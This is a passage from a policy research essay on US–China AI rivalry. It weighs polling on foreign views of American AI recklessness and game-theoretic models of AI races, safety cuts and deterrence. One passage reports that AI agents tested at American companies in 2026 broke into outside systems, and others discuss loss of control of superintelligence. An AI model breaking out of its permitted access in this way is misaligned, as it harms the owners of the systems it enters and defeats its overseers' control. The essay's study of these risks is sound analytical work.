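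The other explanation is that Beijing is negotiating because it believes the danger is real. Xi's remarks about loss of control, the regulator's framework, the draft cybercrime law and Yuyuan Tantian's interest in reporting rules all support this. The case is stronger because some of the evidence comes from domestic documents that would impose duties on Chinese companies. Officials who only wanted to look responsible abroad would not have needed the cybercrime law.

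The two explanations are compatible and more convincing together than alone. Beijing agreed to talks in May, and Xi spoke about loss of control in July, so Amodei's September essay cannot have caused either. Chinese officials seem to have learned more from the progress of their own models and from what Mythos could do. A model's ability to break into computers is better evidence than an essay because a company cannot easily fake it. Chinese leaders could therefore think that Amodei was trying to hold China back and that Trump was talking nonsense, and still decide from the models that AI was dangerous.

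Beijing may also be talking because the dialogue is useful and demands little of it. The dialogue gives China the equal place in AI governance that it has long wanted, and it helps keep trade relations calm. He Lifeng, who leads it for China, is also the country's chief trade negotiator. Chow reports that former American officials defended the talks because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses, and Chinese officials almost certainly saw the same advantage for themselves. If Beijing would probably have attended for these reasons anyway, its attendance is weak evidence of how much it fears AI.

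A warning through the incident channel about a Chinese failure would be much better evidence. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of an AI agent and Beijing told Washington within hours, Beijing would embarrass itself, reveal what its laboratories could do and perhaps give the Americans an argument for new chip controls. A government that wanted only prestige or calmer trade relations would be tempted to keep quiet.

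## How much of the foreign view of American recklessness comes from the rhetoric?

Chinese officials complained of American hostility before and after the three signals of 2025, so their complaints can't show that the signals changed anyone's mind. To show that Vance, Lutnick or the Action Plan made foreigners think America was reckless, a researcher would have to measure that belief before and after each signal and compare the change with that among similar people who never heard the signal.

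Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of Chinese adults believed in January 2025 that American leaders would accept a high chance of an AI disaster in order to be first. By March, the share was 45 per cent among those who had heard about the Paris speech and 40 per cent among those who had not. Belief rose 15 points in the first group, but 10 of those points would probably have come anyway, perhaps because of tariffs, so the speech accounts for about 5. Even 5 may be too many, because people who hear about foreign speeches also hear more other news from America. A researcher could avoid that problem by randomly choosing who reads the speech.

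No published survey, interview study or expert dialogue appears to cover whether foreigners think the United States is careless with AI. Pollsters do ask about AI in general, including whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks and whether people trust institutions to manage it. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's research institute HAI, draws on several large surveys of this kind covering more than 30 countries.

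The best baseline for Chinese opinion is the Jamestown Foundation's 2024 *Survey* of elite Chinese students. It found that 43 per cent opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 35 per cent supported one. A version on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that 61 per cent thought AI development would not be safe unless China and the United States cooperated. Researchers could ask the same questions again, but the answers would not show whether students think Americans are careless, because a student who doubts that the two countries will cooperate may be thinking of American hostility, Chinese hostility or both.

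### What pollsters did ask

The closest survey question about AI is in Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which reports whether people in 25 countries trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. A median of 37 per cent did and 48 per cent did not. For China, the figures were 27 and 60 per cent. According to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), the people counted as distrustful had answered "not too much" or "no trust".

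Pew interviewed people outside the United States from 8 January to 26 April 2025, so some answered before Vance spoke in Paris on 11 February and others afterwards. The published totals combine the two groups. Someone with the individual answers could compare them in any country where interviewing started before the speech and continued after it.

Even that comparison would measure trust in regulation rather than perceived recklessness. A respondent might distrust Washington because Congress rarely passes laws about technology, or because they expect the government to favour American companies, without thinking that its leaders would risk catastrophe. Answers also varied with people's general opinion of the United States. In Turkey, 57 per cent of those who liked the country trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 per cent of those who disliked it.

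The London consultancy Public First asked people about AI models rather than governments. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that respondents trusted models from their own country most, then Japanese models, with American models just behind. Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust. Outside the United States, 19 per cent of people did not trust an American model, though most people who distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. More than three-quarters of respondents thought it important to keep their data in their own country, so some of the distrust may be about privacy.

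The Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, has asked Australians since 2006 how much they trust the United States "to act responsibly in the world". Its *Global powers and world leaders* (2026) reports that the share with at least some trust fell from 56 per cent in 2024 to 36 per cent in 2025 and 31 per cent in 2026. The share never dropped below 51 per cent in Trump's first term. This question is the closest any of these pollsters came to asking about recklessness, but it does not mention AI, and "in the world" covers wars, alliances and trade.

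The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity*, a joint project with Emory University, reports that the share of respondents in China who saw the United States as a threat to their country's national security rose from 61 per cent in the summer of 2025 to 73 per cent in the following autumn and winter. The researchers used the first wave as a pilot to refine the wording of their questions, so new wording may account for part of the rise.

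The timing also counts against the speech and the renaming as causes of that rise. Both came before the first interviews, so the 61 per cent already included any immediate effect they had. The Action Plan appeared during the first wave and could have contributed. But when those who saw a threat were asked what it consisted of, 83 per cent chose Taiwan and 80 per cent chose international economics and trade. In addition, 68 per cent of respondents thought that the two countries had common interests in technological innovation, which would be surprising if they were alarmed by how America develops its technology.

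*Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, reports that 17 per cent of Chinese adults considered the United States a friend. The figure comes from a telephone poll that the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center ran in spring 2025.

Fu Ying's Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University asked more directly about dangerous AI. For its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), respondents rated 17 challenges from 1 to 5 by how much they threatened China. "Uncontrolled" general or super AI averaged 2.86, and the use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields averaged 3.05. Strategic competition with the United States scored highest, at 3.60. About 30 per cent rated uncontrolled AI a high or very high threat, compared with about 60 per cent for strategic competition with the United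 States. The centre did not ask whose AI respondents feared, or whether they thought Americans were handling theirs badly.

| Poll | Interviews | Respondents | Subject of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 8 January to 26 April 2025 | 28,333 adults outside the US | Trust in the US to regulate AI effectively |
| Public First | 2026 | Over 18,000 people in 15 countries | Trust in AI models by country of origin |
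| Lowy Institute | 2006 to 2026, not every year | Australians | Trust in the US to act responsibly in the world |
| Chicago Council and Carter Center | 25 April to 16 June 2025 | 1,002 Chinese adults | Whether the US is a friend to China |
| Carter Center and Emory | 7 July to 15 August 2025; 27 October 2025 to 1 January 2026 | 1,428, then 2,506 Chinese adults | Whether the US threatens China's national security |
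| Tsinghua | 1 to 11 July and 5 to 11 September 2025 | 2,000 Chinese adults | How far various dangers threaten China |

None of these polls measured belief in American recklessness. To do that, pollsters would have to ask how likely American leaders think a catastrophe is and how much risk those leaders would accept to win. A Chinese respondent could think that Americans test their AI very carefully and still call America a threat because it arms Taiwan. An Australian could think that America was behaving irresponsibly over tariffs and have no opinion about its laboratories. The rise from 61 to 73 per cent in the share who saw a threat therefore doesn't show whether belief in American recklessness rose, fell or stayed the same.

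### Tariffs and the general fall in America's reputation

If tariffs drive opinion of the United States, it should worsen when they rise and recover when they fall, whatever officials say about AI. The Chicago Council was already conducting a survey on 12 May 2025, when the two governments announced a trade deal that lowered tariffs. The share of respondents who called the United States a friend rose from 13 per cent before the announcement to 20 per cent afterwards, and support for a policy of friendly cooperation with it rose from 18 to 28 per cent.

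These are small samples. If about four in ten interviews came before the deal, as the averages imply, chance alone could produce a gap of about six points, even with the pollsters' own adjustment for their sampling method. The seven-point rise is therefore only just convincing, and the ten-point rise in support for cooperation is more convincing. People who answered the telephone late in the survey may also have differed from those who answered early.

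Still, this is the best evidence that any particular event changed Chinese opinion of America in 2025. The later interview period also included 3 June, when Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute. Opinion in those weeks was better than before the trade deal, so any damage from the renaming was too small to cancel the improvement.

Tariffs also hurt America's reputation among its allies. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 42,151 people in 36 countries, not including China, conducted between February and May 2026. It covered Trump's handling of eight issues, which did not include AI. A median of 77 per cent disapproved of his handling of tariffs, more than for any other issue. In Canada, the share who called the United States a reliable partner had fallen from 83 per cent in 2022 to 35 per cent. The war with Iran began during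 the survey, and a statistical analysis suggested that opinion of America worsened in some countries as the war continued.

Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) reports on the same round of interviews. A loss of reputation on this scale could lower trust in American AI policy even among people who never heard of Vance's speech. That may partly explain why Australians' trust dropped sharply in 2025 and again in 2026.

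By contrast, Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that trust in ChatGPT and Gemini rose over the year in nearly every country the company tracks. Laughlin's *The AI Trust Report* describes trust in AI as stable or rising in most countries outside the English-speaking world. If the dismissals had persuaded many foreigners that American AI was dangerous, more of them would probably have become wary of using it. This is only modest evidence, because people can trust a chatbot and still distrust the government of the country that made it, but it suggests that most people angry with Washington were angry about something other than its rhetoric on AI safety.

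### Chip export controls

People who resent export controls would likely complain that America is shutting China out and say little about accidents. They would also likely complain as much under a president who talks about AI safety as under one who mocks it. The Chinese Foreign Ministry fits this pattern well, since it was already objecting to Biden's controls in January 2025.

In the Tsinghua survey, 79 per cent of ordinary respondents agreed that American strategy was "attempting to contain China's development and rise", while 13 per cent agreed that America wanted healthy competition. About 44 per cent rated a technological blockade of China a high or very high threat, well above the share who gave uncontrolled AI that rating.

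The same complaint was prominent in September 2026. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that China accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry". In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) describes a warning by Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to state television, that AI safety talks could become another attempt at containment. She connects this suspicion to Washington's use of "national security" to justify blacklisting.

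Opinion in countries that heard the same speeches but face no chip controls would help separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of the controls. If Brazilians were as likely as Chinese people to have come to see America as reckless, the controls could not be the main reason.

### What American companies did

In July 2026 the public learned that AI agents being tested at American companies had broken into outside systems. Of the causes other than rhetoric, this one bears most directly on carelessness, because the break-ins are evidence of poor control. A foreigner who thinks America is reckless with AI because of its tariffs has confused two subjects.

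If the incidents caused people to believe that America is careless, that belief should have spread from the summer of 2026, including among people who had never heard of the Paris speech. People who hold it should also mention the agents or the companies when they explain why. Pew's 2026 interviews ended in May, too early to show any of this.

Chinese policymakers seem to notice what AI systems can do. Chan writes in *China is scared of AI* that they quickly saw what Anthropic's Mythos model meant for national security. Earlier in 2026, many Chinese users downloaded OpenClaw, a tool for automating tasks with AI agents, and officials soon warned that it could leak data. Cai and Wang, the Fudan scholars who came closest to calling America reckless, also based their argument mainly on American conduct in 2026.

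Chan also offers a reason why the dismissals may have alarmed few people in Beijing. He thinks Chinese policymakers believe that rapidly self-improving AI, which many Americans fear most, is a long way off. They worry more about deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that discuss forbidden subjects and threats to social stability. A policymaker who doubts that catastrophe is near would probably not think an American reckless for playing it down.

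The incidents and the rhetoric may have worked together. A foreigner who was unconcerned by Vance's remark about "hand-wringing" in 2025 might have remembered it when the agents broke out, and decided that the Americans had been warned and had not cared. Neither the speech nor the incidents would then have had the full effect alone. A before-and-after poll in February 2025 would have been too early to measure the speech's delayed effect, while one in August 2026 might have led analysts to attribute the whole change to the incidents. An experiment could separate the effects by giving some people only the speech, some only the news of the incidents, some both and some neither.

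### Distrust older than 2025

Chinese opinion of the United States was already poor before Vance took office. Kafura and colleagues cite a Tsinghua survey from April 2024 in which 81 per cent had an unfavourable view of the US government. A 2020 Eurasia Group Foundation poll found 39 per cent favourable, 28 per cent unfavourable and the rest neutral. The questions differ, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but most of it seems to have come under Biden, whose government talked openly about catastrophe from AI.

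If older distrust explains why foreigners see America as reckless, that view should have been about as common in 2024 as in 2025, and it should have changed little when US officials dismissed AI safety. People should also interpret new statements to fit the view they already hold.

In the Tsinghua survey, Chinese favourability towards the United States rose from 1.85 out of 5 in 2024 to 2.38 in 2025, the highest in three years. The share who thought relations had improved over the past year rose from 8 to 28 per cent. The centre added neutral answers to some questions in 2025 and adjusted the older figures to match, so the new format may explain part of the change. The Carter Center recorded a small decline later that year, from 37 to 34 out of 100. The two results are compatible because they cover different months, and neither suggests that the Chinese public had turned against America over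 an AI speech in February.

The Tsinghua researchers may already have data that could help answer this question. They interviewed people in early July and again in early September, before and after the Action Plan, but their published report combines the two rounds. If they compared each round's answers about uncontrolled AI and American strategy, they could at least see whether opinion had changed.

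### Do foreign audiences revise their views after a leader speaks?

Yusaku Horiuchi and Alexander Agadjanian tested this in Japan between 26 April and 2 May 2017, a few months after Trump first took office (*Since Trump's election, the U.S. image abroad has plummeted*, 2018). More than 3,000 people each read one American policy message of about 40 words and then rated the United States. The researchers randomly varied the speaker (Trump or an unnamed congressman), whether the message was cooperative or uncooperative, and the subject (security or educational and cultural exchange). In one uncooperative version, Trump demanded that Japan pay for all of its own protection.

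In *Has Trump Damaged the U.S. Image Abroad?* (Agadjanian and Horiuchi, 2020), whether a message was cooperative affected opinion of the United States about four times as much as whether it carried Trump's name. An uncooperative message about exchanges from a congressman made opinion 0.22 points worse on a scale that combined four questions about the country. Trump's name made opinion considerably worse when the message was uncooperative, but had no significant effect when it was cooperative.

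*Trump and US soft power* (2021), by contrast, analyses Pew's 2017 survey and attributes most of the negative foreign opinion of Trump's leadership to his personality. But people who dislike a president's policies may judge his character more harshly, and a survey taken at one time can't easily separate the effects of policy and personality. The Japanese experiment is better evidence on this point because participants were randomly assigned what to read.

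The experiment shows that an American politician's words can change foreign opinion within minutes, but not that the change lasts or would happen in China. The subjects, recruited through an online work platform, were younger and better educated than the Japanese public. The researchers chose Japan partly because most people there liked America. Opinion may not fall much further in a country where most people already dislike it.

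The messages also differed from the signals of 2025 in that each concerned something America would do, or refuse to do, for Japan. Vance's threat to resist European rules resembles the uncooperative messages, but his mockery of people who worry about safety does not, because it took nothing away from anyone abroad. The experiment therefore gives more reason to expect that the speech would make Europeans like America less than that it would make them think America reckless.

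The Tsinghua survey included an experiment in which Chinese respondents rated the United States out of 100. Beforehand, one group read positive news reports about trade between the two countries, another read negative ones, a third read neutral ones and a control group read nothing. The control group's average rating was 40.67. Negative news lowered this to 35.27 and positive news raised it to 48.05. Neutral news raised it most, to 49.82, perhaps because even a plain report was friendlier than what people had in mind.

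Chinese opinion of America could therefore still fall, and a single exposure to news can move it by five to nine points. But the news reports were about trade, and the respondents rated America in general. In the same survey, 81 per cent said they learned about other countries from news media. Most Chinese people who heard about Vance's speech probably did so through Chinese journalists, whose choice of tone may have mattered as much as his words.

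Research on leaders with a reputation for madness seems closer to the subject. The "madman theory", which Richard Nixon adopted, holds that a leader whom others think unstable can frighten them into concessions. In *Crazy like a Fox?*, McManus ran the first large statistical test of the theory, using news reports to identify leaders with this reputation. She found that the reputation hurt general deterrence, the ability to discourage challenges before a crisis begins. McManus (2019) later corrected a coding error that had affected all her main results, and reported that most of the changes did not alter her conclusions.

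In *Madman or Mad Genius*, Schwartz ran five survey experiments and found that seeming mad gives a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries but hurts the leader significantly at home. In a later summary, McManus argues that a reputation for madness makes a leader's threats more believable and promises of peace less believable.

These studies mostly examine what happens once a leader has a reputation for madness, whereas the question about 2025 is whether words created one. A government could also be reckless about AI without being mad, since a rational government might accept a high risk of catastrophe if it wanted badly enough to win. McManus distinguishes leaders who seem mad because of what they want from those who seem mad because of how they behave, according to an overview from Tufts University. A government that valued being first above avoiding disaster would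 belong in the first group, but none of these studies seem to test whether a dismissive speech about technology would give a government that reputation.

### Officials, specialists and publics

Chinese officials may see the United States as reckless, but the rhetoric probably explains little of any such view. Their public complaints are about containment and began before Vance spoke, and their own warnings about loss of control grew as AI models improved. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing in September 2026 that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI, which suggests he thought the Americans could still be persuaded. Confidence in this assessment is low because what officials privately believe matters most, and no outsider has measured it.

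The rhetoric probably had a small to moderate effect on specialists. Xiao and others cited the Action Plan as evidence that Washington had put speed ahead of precaution, so official words did shape their view of American priorities. Few inferred recklessness in 2025, and those who came near it in 2026 could cite new American conduct. Others blamed both countries, including analysts who told CBS News (*U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*) that the race between them could drive humanity "off a cliff". The published articles support this judgement reasonably well, but they leave out specialists who followed the rhetoric and never wrote about it.

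The rhetoric probably had almost no effect on the Chinese public. When pollsters asked what worried them about America, respondents named Taiwan and trade. Their opinion of the United States improved after a tariff deal and was more favourable in 2025 than the year before. Even without a poll on recklessness itself, this is the firmest of the judgements about China, because the public had barely heard the statements.

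People in allied countries lost a great deal of trust in America at about the same time, so there is more change to explain. Trump's way of talking to allies may explain a fair amount of it, if the Japanese results apply to other allies. His officials' remarks about AI safety can't have contributed more than a little, because they were a tiny part of what people in those countries heard from Washington, compared with tariffs, Greenland and a war with Iran.

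## What would a belief in American recklessness lead a rival to do?

A government that believed America was reckless with AI could respond in opposite ways. It might cut its own precautions to avoid leaving the most dangerous competitor in front. Or it might take more care, because two careless countries are more likely to cause a disaster than one. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of technology races that help show when each response makes sense.

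### The basic race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

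A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The e stands for "enmity". When e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The three researchers then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest case, nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, so each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team's expected gain is ε × se/μ. The cut also adds ε to the chance that the team's AI fails, which matters only if the team wins, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at total safety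 if that formula gives more than 1.

With two teams, a μ of 1 and maximum enmity, s is 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose total safety. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
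| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity between teams always makes the race safer. So does a higher μ, which makes skill count for more and cutting corners for less. Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know how skilled they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak skimps on safety to compensate, and teams that know they are almost level skimp to get ahead.

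Every team in this model has the same payoffs, so no team has reason to wonder whether a rival minds disasters less than it does. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertainty about safety levels as a possible refinement but do not add it. Their results therefore don't directly cover a belief in recklessness, but they are relevant to the more common Chinese belief that Washington wants to hold China back. Losing to a country that would use its victory against you is worse than losing to one that would share the benefits, so this belief raises enmity. In the model, greater enmity is enough to make the race more dangerous, even if no team thinks another is careless.

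### Adding luck and different attitudes to disaster

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which the state with the higher score usually wins, but luck also affects the result. It calls a race "decisive" if a small lead makes victory very likely. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning by more. In this model, knowing a rival's capability tends to make the race safer, since a state that sees it is far behind has little to gain from taking risks. Such openness does more harm than secrecy only in highly decisive races.

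They also allow for some states minding a disaster more than others. A state that minds a great deal chooses less safety against a rival that minds less than against one that minds equally. Based on research about military casualties, they assume that democracies are careful and autocracies careless. A Chinese official who believed the United States was reckless would reverse the roles, but the same reasoning would apply. The belief could have this effect even if it were wrong, because a state can respond only to what it expects its rival to do.

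The missile race of the 1950s suggests that boasting about a lead can make a rival speed up, although the false belief in that case was about capability, not recklessness. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviets hoped the Americans would think themselves too far behind to compete. The US Air Force did believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the Americans responded by hurrying to build more missiles. In 1961 they learned that they had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 they had more than 1,000.

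### A worked game

Suppose a government, say China's, must choose between taking care and rushing, and doesn't know whether its rival is careful or reckless. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that winning is worth 100, losing 20 and a catastrophe −100, whoever causes it.

The chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if the government wins after taking care and 20 per cent if it wins after rushing. It is 5 per cent if a careful rival wins and 30 per cent if a reckless one does. Against a careful rival, the government has a 50 per cent chance of winning if it takes care and 70 per cent if it rushes. Against a reckless rival, which is itself rushing, those chances fall to 30 and 50 per cent.

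Winning carefully is then worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90, and winning by rushing is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. Losing to a careful rival is worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 100 = 14, and losing to a reckless one is worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −16. Against a careful rival, taking care is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 14 = 52. The table gives the other results and those for a much worse catastrophe.

| Own choice | Rival | Overall chance of catastrophe | Payoff if catastrophe is −100 | Payoff if catastrophe is −400 |
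|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Careful | 5% | 52 | 37 |
| Rush | Careful | 15.5% | 46.2 | −0.3 |
| Care | Reckless | 22.5% | 15.8 | −51.7 |
| Rush | Reckless | 25% | 22 | −53 |

If catastrophe is valued at −100, care is the better choice against a careful rival and rushing is better against a reckless one. If p is the probability the government assigns to its rival being reckless, care is worth 52 − 36.2p and rushing is worth 46.2 − 24.2p. The two are equal when p is about 0.48. The analyst in the earlier Bayesian example reached 0.5 after hearing a dismissive speech. At that probability, rushing is worth 34.1 and care is worth 33.9, so he would advise rushing by a narrow margin.

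A reckless rival is more likely to win than a careful one, and more dangerous if it does. Either difference alone would be just enough to make rushing the better choice. If the reckless rival were faster than a careful one but just as safe, rushing would score higher, 37 to 36.8. If it were more dangerous but no faster, rushing would score higher, 37.2 to 37. An official who thinks the Americans are fast may therefore recommend the same policy as one who thinks they are careless, and an outsider could not tell from the policy which official had persuaded the government.

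A government's beliefs about American recklessness matter less the worse it thinks losing would be. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that whoever first builds superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. A government that held this view might consider losing as bad as a catastrophe. If losing is scored at −100, rushing scores 12 and care scores −5 even when the other side is careful, so learning that the Americans were careful would not slow this government down.

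### When catastrophe is bad enough

If catastrophe is valued at −400, care is the best choice against both kinds of rival, whatever the government believes about its rival. The margin against a reckless rival is thin, with care scoring −51.7 and rushing −53. Care is better against such a rival only when catastrophe is worse than −348. When catastrophe is milder than about −45, rushing is better against either kind. The government's opinion of its rival can change its choice only when the value of catastrophe is between −348 and about −45.

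Other models have a similar middle range. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states choose between pausing the development of superintelligence and racing, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. Suppose the two are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. The paper's formulas then imply that both states race if the harm from a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. Above about 8.9 times, each should pause even if the other races. Between these limits, each prefers to match the other's choice, so the outcome depends on how they read each other's intentions. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology lowers the two limits to roughly 0.8 and 2.2.

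This is a preprint, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Readers can check the mathematics, but the claim that governments increasingly fear loss of control deserves more caution. It rests mostly on events from 2023 and 2024, such as Biden's order and the Bletchley summit, and leaves out the American reversal of 2025. The paper also assumes that both states know how bad a catastrophe would be. In practice, Washington and Beijing may disagree about this, and each may be wrong about what the other thinks.

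*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. The danger depends on how far the leading company's technology is ahead of that research. The paper mainly studies equilibria in which companies respond to the current state of the race. If the danger is low, racing is the only such equilibrium. If it is moderate, both racing and restraint are possible. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader can pause until safety research catches up. The companies in the model care only about profit, but Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China.

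*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a contrary argument, using a model of when to deploy artificial general intelligence. In the model, the loss from a shared catastrophe enters every competitor's payoff in the same way and cancels out when each decides whether to wait. A worse catastrophe therefore gives no competitor more reason to wait.

One change to the worked game reproduces this result. If a reckless rival's victory carried a 42.5 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 30, the overall chance would be 31.25 per cent whether the government took care or rushed. The size of the catastrophe would then not affect the choice. With an even more reckless rival, rushing would lower the overall danger by keeping that rival from winning, so a worse catastrophe would be a stronger reason to rush. A terrible enough danger is therefore least likely to make everyone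 careful when one side thinks the other is extremely reckless.

To reach that conclusion, a government also has to believe that its own rushed project would be much safer than its rival's. Each side could easily believe this of its own project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related case for America in 2024, arguing that a healthy lead would let it give up some of its advantage to work on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) replies that he assumed Washington would regard safety as an important goal, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for it.

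### Responses other than rushing

A government that feared American recklessness could try to negotiate. In the worked game it gets 52 if both sides take care and at most 22 against a reckless rival, so a reliable agreement would be worth far more than extra speed. But a reckless partner has more reason to cheat, so the agreement would need inspections that could detect cheating. Negotiations are more likely to succeed if Washington is merely mistaken about the danger, because Chinese evidence of a serious failure might then change its mind.

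*The IAEA Solution*, a paper whose title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes another possible agreement, in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side complies because it benefits. China would be the country behind, and it might reasonably doubt that the United States would share much while restricting its access to chips.

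China could also share safety research without waiting for an agreement. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, and that the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the worked game, if Chinese research made a reckless America's AI as safe as a careful rival's without slowing America down, a careful China's payoff would rise from 15.8 to 36.8, while rushing would raise it only to 22. This depends on America using the research, which a reckless government might do if it caused no delay but probably wouldn't otherwise.

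Threats are another possibility. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which countries deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war it could not survive. In principle such threats could restrain a country that nobody trusts.

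Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, discuss a similar world and are unsure whether it would be stable. Countries would need to see each other's projects and be able to damage them. That may be possible while training the best models takes many thousands of advanced chips, but it may not remain so. Laboratories would also need security that keeps out terrorists but lets in foreign spies, which would be hard to arrange. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this world as high and the risk of losing control of AI as moderate. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI, and they prefer a halt to relying on the threat of sabotage.

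Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a major AI programme, and find it hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another's data centres over seemingly harmless research. They think a government might take that risk if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Deterrence works by making an opponent afraid of the consequences, so it may also be hard to deter a rival that really is reckless and accepts a high chance of catastrophe in order to be first.

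Finally, a rival can court third countries, as China did when it offered to share AI technology in its July 2025 governance plan. More customers and more votes in international bodies would make losing the race less painful. The countries it wins over might also press Washington as a group for restraint. But courting them would do little to prevent an accident in an American laboratory, and China had reasons to want customers and influence long before Vance spoke.

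### Is China behaving as if America were reckless?

China's public conduct doesn't match the model most favourable to rushing, which predicts that a frightened China would drop its safety rules and put its resources into a secret national project. China still requires companies to get approval before they release models, and in 2026 it drafted new duties for them and joined a dialogue with the United States. A government might do this because it thought America reckless and a catastrophe extremely damaging, or because it wanted to control its own companies and had never considered American recklessness. Chinese efforts to get round American chip controls are no easier to interpret, because a country that merely feared losing would make them too.

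Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be racing toward superintelligence. They see less secrecy and looser control of technology than in the nuclear arms race, and no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They also question how consistently the United States has raced, since it has at times loosened its export controls, for example by allowing conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. However, it tightened the controls again in November 2026.

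Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race, as saying that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these people probably believe it, and others may be exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which can gain from a policy of racing. The story also has official support. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence.

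Some evidence points the other way. Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, according to an American Enterprise Institute article that Roussel and colleagues cite. Wu also called artificial general intelligence the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

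Wu's plans show that at least one large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, but not that Xi does or that the government would accept a high chance of catastrophe to get it. Still, Beijing could quickly adopt the goal if it came to see superintelligence as a matter of national survival. A government that was secretly racing would also try to look as if it weren't, and a chip shortage could make a country that wanted to race look restrained. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is therefore more convincing about where the story came from than about what Chinese leaders may privately want. It also concerns only the race for superintelligence, and China plainly competes with America for AI customers, talent and prestige.

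The belief that a rival is reckless could also be self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea that it is already racing takes hold. The worked game shows how this could happen between two governments that would both rather take care. If each thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the other is reckless, both rush. If each then wins half the time, with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, each has an expected payoff of 28, instead of the 52 it would have had if both had taken care. Each also sees the other rushing, and may conclude that it was right to be suspicious.

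Secrecy would make this harder to prevent. When Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies can hide new capabilities before deploying them, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a company that breaks it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The same could happen between governments. If Washington kept more of its frontier work secret, Beijing would be less able to discover if its suspicions were wrong, and would have more reason to start its own secret project as a precaution.
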